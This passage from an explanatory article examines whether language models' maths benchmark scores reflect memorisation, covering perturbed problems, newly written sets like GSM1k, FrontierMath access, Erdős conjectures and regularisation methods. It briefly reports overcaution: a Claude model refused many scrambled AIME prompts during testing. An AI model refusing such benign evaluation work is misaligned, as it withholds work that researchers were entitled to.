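In another pair, the original problem is to find all whole numbers n that satisfy an equation, and the only one is 5. The hard variant changes the equation and requires only the smallest n. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini correctly found the solutions 10 and 13 but gave both instead of just 10. It had adapted its method to the new equation, and the only thing it carried over from the original problem was giving every solution.

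Models rarely gave the original problem's answer to a hard variant. This mistake accounted for 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors on the hard variants and 10 of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's 61. For 15 of the 18 models, it made up less than 10% of errors. Huang and colleagues found only one case in which a model wrote the same response to a problem and its variant, so word-for-word recitation explains very little of the drop.

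### Showing the model the original problem

Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt before each variant. This helped nearly every model on the simple variants, with GPT-4o rising from 62.0% to 77.1%. On the hard variants, GPT-4o gained only 3.6 points and o1-mini's score did not change. With the original problem and solution in the prompt, o1-mini solved 24 hard variants that it had failed without them, but failed 24 that it had solved.

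They attribute the losses to a misleading effect, in which the model copies the demonstrated method without recognising that the problem differs from the example. That may well happen, but chance would also produce equal numbers of gains and losses. The model o1-mini solved the problem about the smallest n in only three of four attempts, so two runs with an identical prompt would also disagree on some problems. A second run without the example would have shown how many.

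Their other comparison suggests that the original problem does more good than harm, since on the hard variants it helped 14 of the 15 models more than a random solved problem from the same subject did. They also hypothesise that fine-tuning on a narrow range of problems would make models worse at hard variants, but their prompting experiment doesn't test this.

### Harder problems or misapplied methods

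In a hard variant, the original method fails, and the method that works is usually more difficult. The annotators' definition called for "harder problem-solving skills", and they often raised the degree of a polynomial or chose numbers too large for trial and error. Even a student who had never seen the original would find the variant harder. *Beyond Normalization* (2026), a paper on choosing training problems by difficulty, used the pairs to check a program that predicts a model's accuracy. The program rated the simple variant as easier in most pairs.

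The drop on hard variants therefore reflects both memorisation and greater difficulty, and the inspected errors allow a rough estimate of each share. For 56 problems, o1-mini solved an easier version but failed the hard one. If memorisation caused 40% of those failures, as in the inspected errors, it accounts for 22 problems, or 8 of the 16.5 points o1-mini lost. The same calculation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives 10 of 19.7 points. So memorisation might explain about half of the drop in both models, but with only 20 errors read per model, o1-mini's 40% could plausibly be anywhere between 19% and 64%. A model can also overlook a changed condition through careless reading rather than memorisation.

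Comparing the training and test splits doesn't support the idea that o1-mini memorised particular training problems. The model lost 14.0 points between the simple and hard variants of problems from the training split, and 20.0 points on those from the test split. Memorised solutions to the training problems should have caused a larger drop on the training split. However, many test problems have also leaked into training data, and a memorised technique could affect problems from either split.

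Huang and colleagues used the simple variants as a control, and the results show that small edits alone don't cause the drop. A control for difficulty would keep the mathematics of the hard variant but change its setting and wording until it no longer resembled the original problem. If a model solved this version but failed the hard variant, familiarity with the original would explain the failure.

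Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, ran this kind of control on 97 well-known puzzles, using small edits that made the answers obvious. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, because each meeting changes the difference between the numbers of any two colours by 0 or 3. To finish with one colour, the other two must both reach zero, so the difference between them must also be zero. The differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and none of these can reach zero in steps of 3.

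The edited puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon. Malek and colleagues also disguised the edited versions of 64 puzzles. The disguised chameleon puzzle has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who change teams when they meet.

The models, which included reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the easier lookalikes, often reusing steps from the original solution. Every model did better on the disguised versions, which require the same logic. The lookalikes were therefore not too hard for the models, and their resemblance to the originals must have caused at least part of the failure. Familiarity probably has a smaller effect on MATH-Perturb, because competition problems appear on the web far less often than famous puzzles do.

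Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found a similar pattern when they tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The models solved nearly all the originals but often gave the stock solution to an altered version for which it no longer worked.

### Adding a condition that contradicts the familiar problem

Another way to make the original method fail is to add a condition that rules it out. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, did this to problems from AIME and the hardest level of MATH-500. GPT-4o-mini proposed the new conditions, o4-mini filtered them, and a person with mathematical training reviewed the rest, leaving only 84 of about 1,100 proposals. The researchers also altered well-known puzzles to make them trivial.

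The models often restated a condition correctly and then did not apply it. In a puzzle about a pair of "permanently infertile" rabbits, a reasoning model treated the pair as temporarily infertile and calculated the usual Fibonacci growth. When a prompt said that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a model treated the statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

Training a model to reason at length mostly made this worse. Qwen3-32B solved 43.4% of the altered AIME problems with its reasoning mode off and 29.6% with it on. On the altered puzzles, its score fell from 67.7% to 37.2% when the mode was switched on. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, scored about 66% on the puzzles in both modes.

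Jang and colleagues then cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning at different lengths and made it answer immediately. The table gives its accuracy on the altered AIME problems and the originals.

| Limit on reasoning | Altered problems | Original problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 51.5% | 28.7% |
| 6,000 tokens | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 36.0% | 57.4% |
| No added limit | 29.6% | 72.8% |

With 2,000 tokens, the model did better on the altered problems than on the originals. More reasoning improved its results on the originals but worsened them on the altered problems. Difficulty alone can't explain this reversal, because more reasoning shouldn't make a hard problem harder. When the researchers compared each paragraph of the model's reasoning with solutions to the original and altered problems, the wrong attempts increasingly resembled the original solution as they went on.

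There were only 34 altered AIME problems, and the model may sometimes have had good reason to doubt an odd condition. When Jang and colleagues told it that the problem contained no typos and that it must follow the instructions, its accuracy rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, depending on the wording. As with the kiwi question, some of the errors come from the model guessing what the questioner meant. Even with the best wording, its accuracy was far below the 72.8% it reached on the original problems.

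### Swapping a given number with the answer

Writing changed-method variants by hand takes experts, and a language model asked to write them may get the answers wrong. *REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids both difficulties by reversing an existing problem, so that the old answer becomes a given and one of the given numbers becomes the new answer. The problem about Mara's pens would become "Pens come in packs of 12. Mara buys some packs, gives away 15 pens and has 45 left. How many packs did she buy?" The answer is (45 + 15)/12 = 5. A learner that had stored the old answer would still say 45, and one that multiplies the first two numbers and subtracts the next would get 12 × 15 − 45 = 135.

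The method has four steps:

1. A program hides one number in the original problem.
2. It adds the original answer as a known fact and asks for the hidden number.
3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrites the result as a natural problem.
4. Gemini 3 Flash solves the new problem, rejecting it if the text gives the answer away or allows several answers, and a program compares its solution with the hidden number.

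If a candidate fails, the process starts again. This process produced usable versions of 96 out of 100 GSM8K problems, all 100 MATH-500 problems tested and 28 of the 30 problems in each AIME. One rejected candidate hid the number of people who must not sit together at a table but still named all three, so a reader could count them.

Zhao and colleagues tested 20 open models on six benchmarks, with ten attempts per problem. Each cell in the table gives the average accuracy on the original problems and then on the reversed ones.

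| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 96.6% / 96.5% | 69.0% / 74.2% | 41.8% / 28.9% |
| Nemotron-32B | 93.2% / 89.0% | 54.4% / 47.8% | 20.0% / 13.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.0% / 96.1% | 79.0% / 75.5% | 16.4% / 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.1% / 41.4% | 29.7% / 31.6% | 0.4% / 11.1% |

Reversing the problems lowered some scores and raised others. The large gains on AIME are probably due largely to guessing, because the original answers are hard to guess, while the hidden number in a reversed problem comes from the problem's text and is often small. The limit of 8,192 tokens per AIME solution may also have cut off models that reason at length.

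On MATH-500, the average accuracy of all the models changed little, from 51.7% on the original problems to 53.9% on the reversed ones. Yet for 13.5% of the problems, the typical model solved the original and failed the reversed version. These failures were concentrated on reversed problems that were hard for the models in general. Across models, 72% of attempts at those problems failed, compared with 46% for all the reversed MATH-500 problems.

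Zhao and colleagues argue that difficulty does not fully explain the failures, because models from the same family tended to fail on the same problems. On MATH-500, the average overlap between two models' failures was 38% within a family and 18% across families. Either shared training data or shared gaps in skill could produce this pattern.

Models rarely gave the original answer to the reversed problem. On MATH-500, they did so in 1.5% of the cases where they had solved the original and failed the reversed version, and the share did not exceed 3.7% on any benchmark. Even these cases are ambiguous, because the reversed problem states the original answer and a model could have copied it from there. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence of memorisation suggestive.

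Reversed problems may also be useful as training data. Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train four small models on 1,000 GSM8K problems plus either reversed versions of those problems or a second copy of them. Models trained with the reversed versions scored higher in 17 of 24 comparisons, though often by only a point or two. For each benchmark, the researchers picked the saved version of each model that scored best on it, so the scores are too high for both kinds of training.

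### Whether newer models still have the gap

The models in the MATH-Perturb table all date from 2024 or earlier. Huang and colleagues later added reasoning models from early 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to their leaderboard. The strongest models of 2026 have not yet been tested on changed-method variants, so nobody has shown that the gap has closed.

Among the tests of newer models, *RIDE* (2025) comes closest to this kind of variant. It rewrote AMC and AIME competition problems to make them harder, and both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking did worse on the rewritten versions. Across all the models, scores fell by an average of 21.73% relative to the original score, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 39%. Commercial models generally lost less. Because *RIDE* makes the problems harder on purpose, the drop is weak evidence of memorisation.

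Current models have probably closed the part of the gap that came from difficulty. MATH-Perturb's hard variants are still high-school competition problems, and Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 problems in the 2026 AIME. The strongest models that Golikov and colleagues tested also did well on scrambled AIME problems, apart from Claude, which refused many of the prompts. Neither result shows what a model does when one condition changes in a problem it knows well, because a new exam seldom contains such a problem and scrambling the text leaves the original method intact. Repeating Malek and colleagues' comparison of lookalike and disguised versions on 2026 models would test this directly.

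## Newly written and unsolved problems

A model can't have stored a problem written after its training ended, so new problems test for recall more cleanly than altered ones. But scores on new problems are hard to compare with scores on an old benchmark, because a lower score may only mean that the new problems are harder.

### A second GSM8K

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems intended to be exactly as hard as those in GSM8K. Scale AI, the company where the researchers work, produces training data. They spent about $180,000 on people to write and check the problems. The writers used no language models. Each saw three GSM8K problems with the same number of steps and wrote a new one with that number.

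Other annotators then solved every problem without seeing the intended answer. Disagreements and a quality audit removed 733 of the 2,108 drafts. The remaining problems had slightly larger answers than those in GSM8K. Models make more mistakes with larger numbers, so Zhang and colleagues dropped another 170 problems to make the sizes match.

Tests on people suggest that GSM1k matches GSM8K well. Annotators who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. A check with GPT-2, which is older than GSM8K, is less informative because its largest version solved under 1% of either set.

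The table gives the results for ten of the models. A positive gap means that the model did better on the old problems.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap in points | Gap with a different prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
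| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | −3.8 | 0.1 |

For a model that solves about three quarters of the problems, the gap between its scores on GSM8K and on the new problems has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the largest gaps are hard to explain by chance. With the standard prompt, almost every Phi and Mistral model did better on GSM8K. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama models showed the same tendency less strongly. But phi-2 still solved half of the new problems, so any memorisation added a few points to a score that came mostly from real skill.

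The standard prompt showed each model five solved GSM8K problems. The second prompt used simple problems from elsewhere and a different answer format, and most of the large gaps were smaller with it. Zhang and colleagues say that the same model families look overfitted with either prompt. That holds better for the early Phi models than for Mistral's own models, whose gaps were all at most 2.7 points with the second prompt.

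The strongest models of the time scored almost as well on the new problems as on GSM8K. Either their developers had kept GSM8K out of the training data more carefully, or the models could solve new problems whether or not they had seen GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model only.

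They also measured how likely each model was to generate the GSM8K test problems, using the average log-probability per character. Models that found the text more likely tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The abstract calls this figure r², but the body of the paper calls it the correlation itself, in which case likelihood accounts for only about 13% of the variation in rank. Mixtral 8x22B gave the text the lowest probability of any model and its Instruct version gave it the highest, yet their gaps were 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B gave it a fairly low probability but had one of the largest gaps.

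Leaked text therefore can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained on data that resemble GSM8K, or picked the version of a model that scored best on it. Either would raise scores on the benchmark even if the training data contained no test problems.

The largest gap in the paper's final version is 8 points. A summary by Zhang and colleagues on Scale's website still gives 13%, and that figure continues to circulate. GSM1k has probably lost its value as an unseen test, because the researchers promised to publish it by June 2025.

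### Competitions held after training

Contests supply new problems every year. Dekoninck and colleagues' MathArena platform tests models on competitions such as AIME soon after they take place, when the questions and answers cannot be in the models' training data. Because its problems were new, Wu and colleagues could use AIME 2025 as a control when they tested whether Qwen2.5 could complete MATH-500 problems from memory.

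A newly written problem may reuse the mathematics of an older one. After the 2025 AIME, the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos found close versions of some of its questions already online. The exam's first question asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. In base b these are b + 7 and 9b + 7, and a question on Quora had asked in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. That leaves b = 21 and b = 49, and their sum is 70. A model could have learned everything except the final addition from the older question.

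Contest scores alone also can't show overfitting, because difficulty varies from year to year. A model that scores 90% on one AIME and 80% on the next may have memorised part of the first, or the second may have been harder. Chance could also explain some of the gap, since a score near 90% on 30 questions has a standard error of 5.5 points. New problems also soon appear online, where they can enter training data. Xu and colleagues found 3 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems in one web crawl from early 2025.

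### Who could see FrontierMath

Secret problems stay useful as tests for longer. The research organisation Epoch AI built FrontierMath, the best-known private benchmark in mathematics, from several hundred unpublished problems whose answers a program can check. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is at research level.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the original 300 problems and has both the problems and the solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its role, and did not mention the company when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know who was paying. In the comments on a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by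 OpenAI*, Epoch's staff described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material, and one reply advised them to get it in writing.

A better safeguard is to compare scores on the problems OpenAI could see with scores on the ones it could not. For Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld 20. Epoch AI reported the results for three models in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

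| Model and test | Solved of those OpenAI could see | Solved of those withheld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (best of two runs) | 3 of 28 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 | 10 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 | 11 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI had not seen. Epoch correctly concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro's result gave no evidence of overfitting, but the result doesn't rule it out. The withheld problems are probably easier, which would hide a modest benefit from the solutions OpenAI could see. Testing a model from a company with no access on the same two parts would provide a baseline for their difference in difficulty.

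On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI could see than on the withheld ones, as would be expected from overfitting. Epoch calls the difference statistically insignificant. With about 50 withheld problems, the data are consistent with a true gap anywhere from −5 to 25 points.

Models also solved some problems by methods that the problems' authors had not intended. On a Tier 4 problem in FrontierMath, which allows web search, GPT-5.4 Pro appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint. GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the mathematician Joel Hass, and then solved a harder formulation that he proposed afterwards.

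### Errors in 42% of the problems

Epoch made these comparisons on a flawed version of the benchmark, which it replaced in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gave an initial estimate that 7% of the problems contained errors. In May 2026, a notice on the *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes the corrected version, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

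Correcting the errors in FrontierMath raised scores and left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Epoch posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores probably rose because correct answers had been marked wrong under the old key. The old errors could also help detect leaks, because a model that gives the same wrong answer as the old key has either made the same mistake as the problem's author or seen the key.

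In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* announcement reported 98% on Tier 4. The tier has 43 problems, so the model can have failed only one. It must therefore have solved nearly all the withheld problems, which access to the other solutions can't explain.

### Whether secrecy keeps a benchmark useful

FrontierMath Tier 4 stayed private and still stopped separating the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, looked for this effect, called saturation, in 60 language benchmarks. They scored each benchmark as follows:

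saturation = exp(−(gap / error)²)

The gap is the difference between the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and the error is the uncertainty in that difference. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of 100 problems as if it had 10. If the best model scores 95% on such a test and the fifth-best 93%, the error is 10.6 points and the saturation is 0.97. They count a benchmark as saturated if this value is at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks were.

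The study found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and advises against relying on secrecy alone. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If half of all benchmarks saturate, whether public or private, there is a 1 in 16 chance that none of the four private ones would, so this sample could hardly have shown a benefit from privacy. Benchmark age and the number of test problems had the most consistent links with saturation.

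Saturation is also a poor indicator of memorisation. A benchmark saturates when the top models reach similar scores, whether they recalled the answers or learned to solve the problems. Keeping the problems secret can prevent recall, but the benchmark can still saturate.

### Solutions that nobody had published

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors had solved in their own research but never published. The organisers know that each problem has a solution, and no model can have read it. In the second round, in June 2026, they ran four AI systems on ten problems. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written each one.

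The best system solved six or seven of the ten problems, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). The count is uncertain because the referees passed proofs with small, fixable flaws, and some proofs were borderline. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five on its own. The best system was built around the same model but could use several others when it got stuck.

Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark uses problems that nobody had solved. Bloom, a mathematician, runs a website that catalogues the many hundreds of questions Paul Erdős posed. Bloom chose 68 conjectures, for their difficulty and interest, from the 652 questions still open in August 2026. Each would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it.

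A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. Unlike on AIME, a model cannot score with a lucky guess or a faulty derivation that reaches the right answer. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. Two older OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's Claude Fable models resolved none.

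The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find an argument but fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

With larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved three more of the 68, including a problem that Erdős posed in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Two examples are {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7}, and the second has a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction before 2026 had a largest number of about 0.22 × 2ⁿ.

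GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists, because for every fraction, however small, some set falls below it. It constructed a sequence of ever larger matrices (square tables of numbers) whose determinants shrink towards zero, then turned them into sets with the required property. Lean's checker accepted the proof.

The models could not have recalled finished solutions, because nobody knew a proof or disproof of any of the 68 conjectures in August 2026, and the training data of every model that Epoch had evaluated by late October ended in June or earlier. The repeated attempts are further evidence against recall. GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture, about the colouring of infinite graphs, in all six attempts, and Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments. A model that had memorised a proof would be more likely to produce the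 same one each time.

### Recalled techniques

A new proof can still be made of existing methods. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing a published solution to recombining known techniques in ways that can count as legitimate research. They add that even a famous open problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to tell such a change from a new idea. The disproof of the colouring conjecture, for instance, uses only elementary steps.

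Howlett found that models showed the same strengths on First Proof. They were good at finding obscure references and at trying familiar techniques for as long as it took. On one problem, a model carried out a strategy that the people who posed it had considered but found too tedious.

This leaves it unclear whether the proofs are original, but it does not mean they were memorised. A technique that works on a previously unsolved problem is a general method because it carries over to new problems. If a model applies a technique to a problem that does not meet the technique's conditions, as models did on MATH-Perturb, Lean's checker rejects the proof.

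Using a checker also obscures how often the model misapplies familiar techniques, because the model could do so in most of its attempts and still end up with a correct proof. A solved conjecture therefore shows that the model can find a sound method, but not that it usually does. It is also weak evidence of how the same model would handle a familiar contest problem with one condition changed.

### Overlooked literature

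A problem listed as open may already have a published solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom, whose website lists the problems, pointed out that the model had found existing papers containing the solutions. He had marked a problem as open if he knew of no solution, and nobody had connected those papers with the problems. The literature search was useful, but it did not produce new solutions.

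Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure, and Bloom says that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He chose the benchmark's 68 problems partly to avoid such cases. Most of them have received much attention for decades, so a forgotten solution is unlikely, though a forgotten lemma could still supply much of a proof. Models tested on the benchmark have no internet access but can search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

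The list is also going out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Later models may train on those solutions, so Epoch plans to compare them only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended.

### Successes without a count of failures

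According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao complains that developers announce their successes but not their failures. If a company announces ten solved problems, outsiders can't tell whether it tried ten or a thousand. They often don't know what the attempts cost or how much help mathematicians gave.

Success rates have been low where researchers report how many problems they attempted. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in a public Lean collection and resolved nine, or 2.5%. Some of those nine were variants or parts of problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four problems as unambiguously solved.

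Adamczewski and Bloom spent about $20,000 on the official run of their benchmark and more than $220,000 on all attempts together. GPT-6 Astra solved some problems reliably and others rarely:

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring of infinite graphs (74) | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| Prime factors of sums (126) | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Distinct subset sums (1) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
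| Trees in graphs (548) | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Exponents in graph theory (571) | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The model made 172 further attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none. Reporting only successful attempts does not weaken the case against recall, because a correct proof of an open problem is new however many attempts came before it. But such reporting does limit what we can infer from a single proof about the model's reliability. The model solved two problems in only one of three attempts each, and a developer who published only those successes would have made it look reliable on problems it usually failed to solve.

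## Dropout, weight decay and training noise

A developer with only a few thousand worked solutions has to train on them repeatedly, which encourages memorisation. Regularisation changes the training so that a model fits its training examples less closely, in the hope that it does better on new ones. Its common forms are dropout, weight decay and random noise in the input.

### Dropout step by step

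Suppose one unit in a network adds up five signals, 2, 4, 1, 3 and 5, and gets 15. With a dropout rate of 20%, each signal has a one-in-five chance of being dropped on each training pass. The network divides the remaining signals by 0.8, making them 25% larger, to compensate for the missing ones. The table shows the cases in which exactly one signal is dropped.

| Missing signal | Signals after rescaling | Sum |
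|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 5, 1.25, 3.75, 6.25 | 16.25 |
| 4 | 2.5, 0, 1.25, 3.75, 6.25 | 13.75 |
| 1 | 2.5, 5, 0, 3.75, 6.25 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 2.5, 5, 1.25, 0, 6.25 | 15 |
| 5 | 2.5, 5, 1.25, 3.75, 0 | 12.5 |

The five sums average 15, the same as without dropout. The average over all passes is also 15, although some passes lose several signals and others lose none. After training, the developer turns dropout off, and the unit receives all five signals at their normal size.

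Suppose a network trained with a dropout rate of 0.2 has stored the answer to one training problem in a way that needs ten particular signals at once. All ten survive in only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of passes. In the other passes, recall suffers and the loss rises, so training pushes the network towards answers it can reach by several routes. The extra routes take up room in the weights, so they are more worthwhile for a general method that serves thousands of problems than for a stored answer that serves only one.

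A large network may have room for both memorisation and general problem-solving. Liu, Bauer and Manning (*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, 2025) found that facts were slightly easier to overwrite in models trained without dropout. They suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact. If so, dropout increases the capacity needed to memorise a fact but does not prevent memorisation.

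### Weight decay and noisy inputs

Weight decay's pull towards zero is an extra term in each update of a weight:

new w = w − η × g − η × λ × w

Here w is a weight, g is the step that the optimiser would take to lower the loss, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, the decay shrinks each weight by one part in a million per update. In Nanda and colleagues' small adding network, weight decay had thousands of epochs to remove the stored answers, but fine-tuning runs are far shorter.

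Much stronger weight decay helps when a model pretrains repeatedly on a small amount of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) found that the best setting was 30 times the usual one. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a model with 257 million parameters, trained on many passes over 100 million tokens. Its validation loss was 3.88 with a weight decay of 0.1, and 3.42 after weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes were tuned together.

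Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, saw no clear difference between values of λ from 0.05 to 0.4. The results are compatible, because 30 times 0.1 is 3, far above that range. Strong decay cut the measured overfitting by about 70% on repeated data in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), but it raised the loss when the computing budget was small.

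Noise works on the input instead. A model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and NEFTune, a method for fine-tuning, adds a random amount to every number in it:

noise = 5/√(L × d) × u

L is the number of tokens in the text, d is the length of each embedding, and u is a fresh random number between −1 and 1. The model never receives exactly the same input twice, which makes it harder to tie a stored solution to one exact input. The noise is small, though, and in a text of 400 tokens with embeddings of 1,024 numbers, it changes each number by at most 0.008. In longer texts the change is smaller.

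### Dropout on GSM8K

Cobbe and colleagues applied residual dropout to the GPT-3 models they trained on GSM8K. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total that passes through the whole network. Residual dropout switches off part of each layer's output before the addition, so the total from earlier layers always gets through. The researchers tried several rates and settled on 20%.

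GPT-3 was pretrained without dropout, so its weights were adapted to having every signal present. Introducing 20% dropout at the start of fine-tuning would have given every layer unfamiliar inputs. Cobbe and colleagues therefore pretrained the models further with dropout before fine-tuning them.

Dropout clearly improved fine-tuning across training sets of different sizes. It also clearly improved verifiers that score a whole solution once, but only slightly improved verifiers that give a score after every token. One would expect this difference if dropout works by reducing overfitting, because the every-token verifiers had overfitted less to begin with.

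The improvement in fine-tuning is harder to interpret because Cobbe and colleagues don't describe giving the comparison models the same extra pretraining, so the pretraining may account for part of it. Extra pretraining is a weaker explanation for the verifier results, since it should have helped both kinds of verifier.

### Why pretraining mostly goes without it

Liu and colleagues note that the usual dropout rate fell from 50% in 2012 to 10% in GPT-2, and that the LLaMA report does not mention dropout. To test whether abandoning it was justified, they pretrained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and two Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights. Each training run made one pass through the text, with or without dropout.

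The models without dropout had lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also hurt performance. A model that sees each text once has little chance to overfit, so dropout just slows its learning. Liu and colleagues turned dropout on when they later fine-tuned BERT for two or three epochs, whether or not the model had pretrained with it.

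Jha and colleagues measured how much training text must be repeated before dropout becomes useful. They trained every model of a given size on the same total number of tokens, using either entirely different text or a smaller amount repeated. High dropout rates hurt performance when there was little repetition, but greatly reduced the damage from repetition when there was a lot.

Dropout mattered most for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of the network's many blocks, or experts. Many recent large models use this design. Mixture-of-experts models overfitted sooner than ordinary models. At the smallest size, they got clearly worse from 4 repeats of the training text, compared with 8 for ordinary models. With strong dropout, they did better than ordinary models even when the text was repeated more than 64 times.

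To see why, Jha and colleagues switched off one expert at a time in the trained models. This raised the loss more when the training text had been repeated more, and dropout reduced the increase. Dropout had therefore made the models less dependent on individual experts, as it is supposed to. No form of regularisation they tried did as well as training on entirely new text.

### Repeated mathematics data

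Hiding part of the input is another way to disturb memorisation. Xu and colleagues add a second term to the loss:

loss = loss on the text + c × loss on the text with some tokens masked

The constant c scales the second term. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters that already used strong weight decay, adding this term lowered validation loss from 3.347 to 3.317. The improvement is estimated to match that from training on about 1.3 times as much text.

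Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied masking to mathematics in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*. They first trained a model repeatedly on the same mathematics data without masking. Its accuracy peaked at around 50 epochs and then fell sharply.

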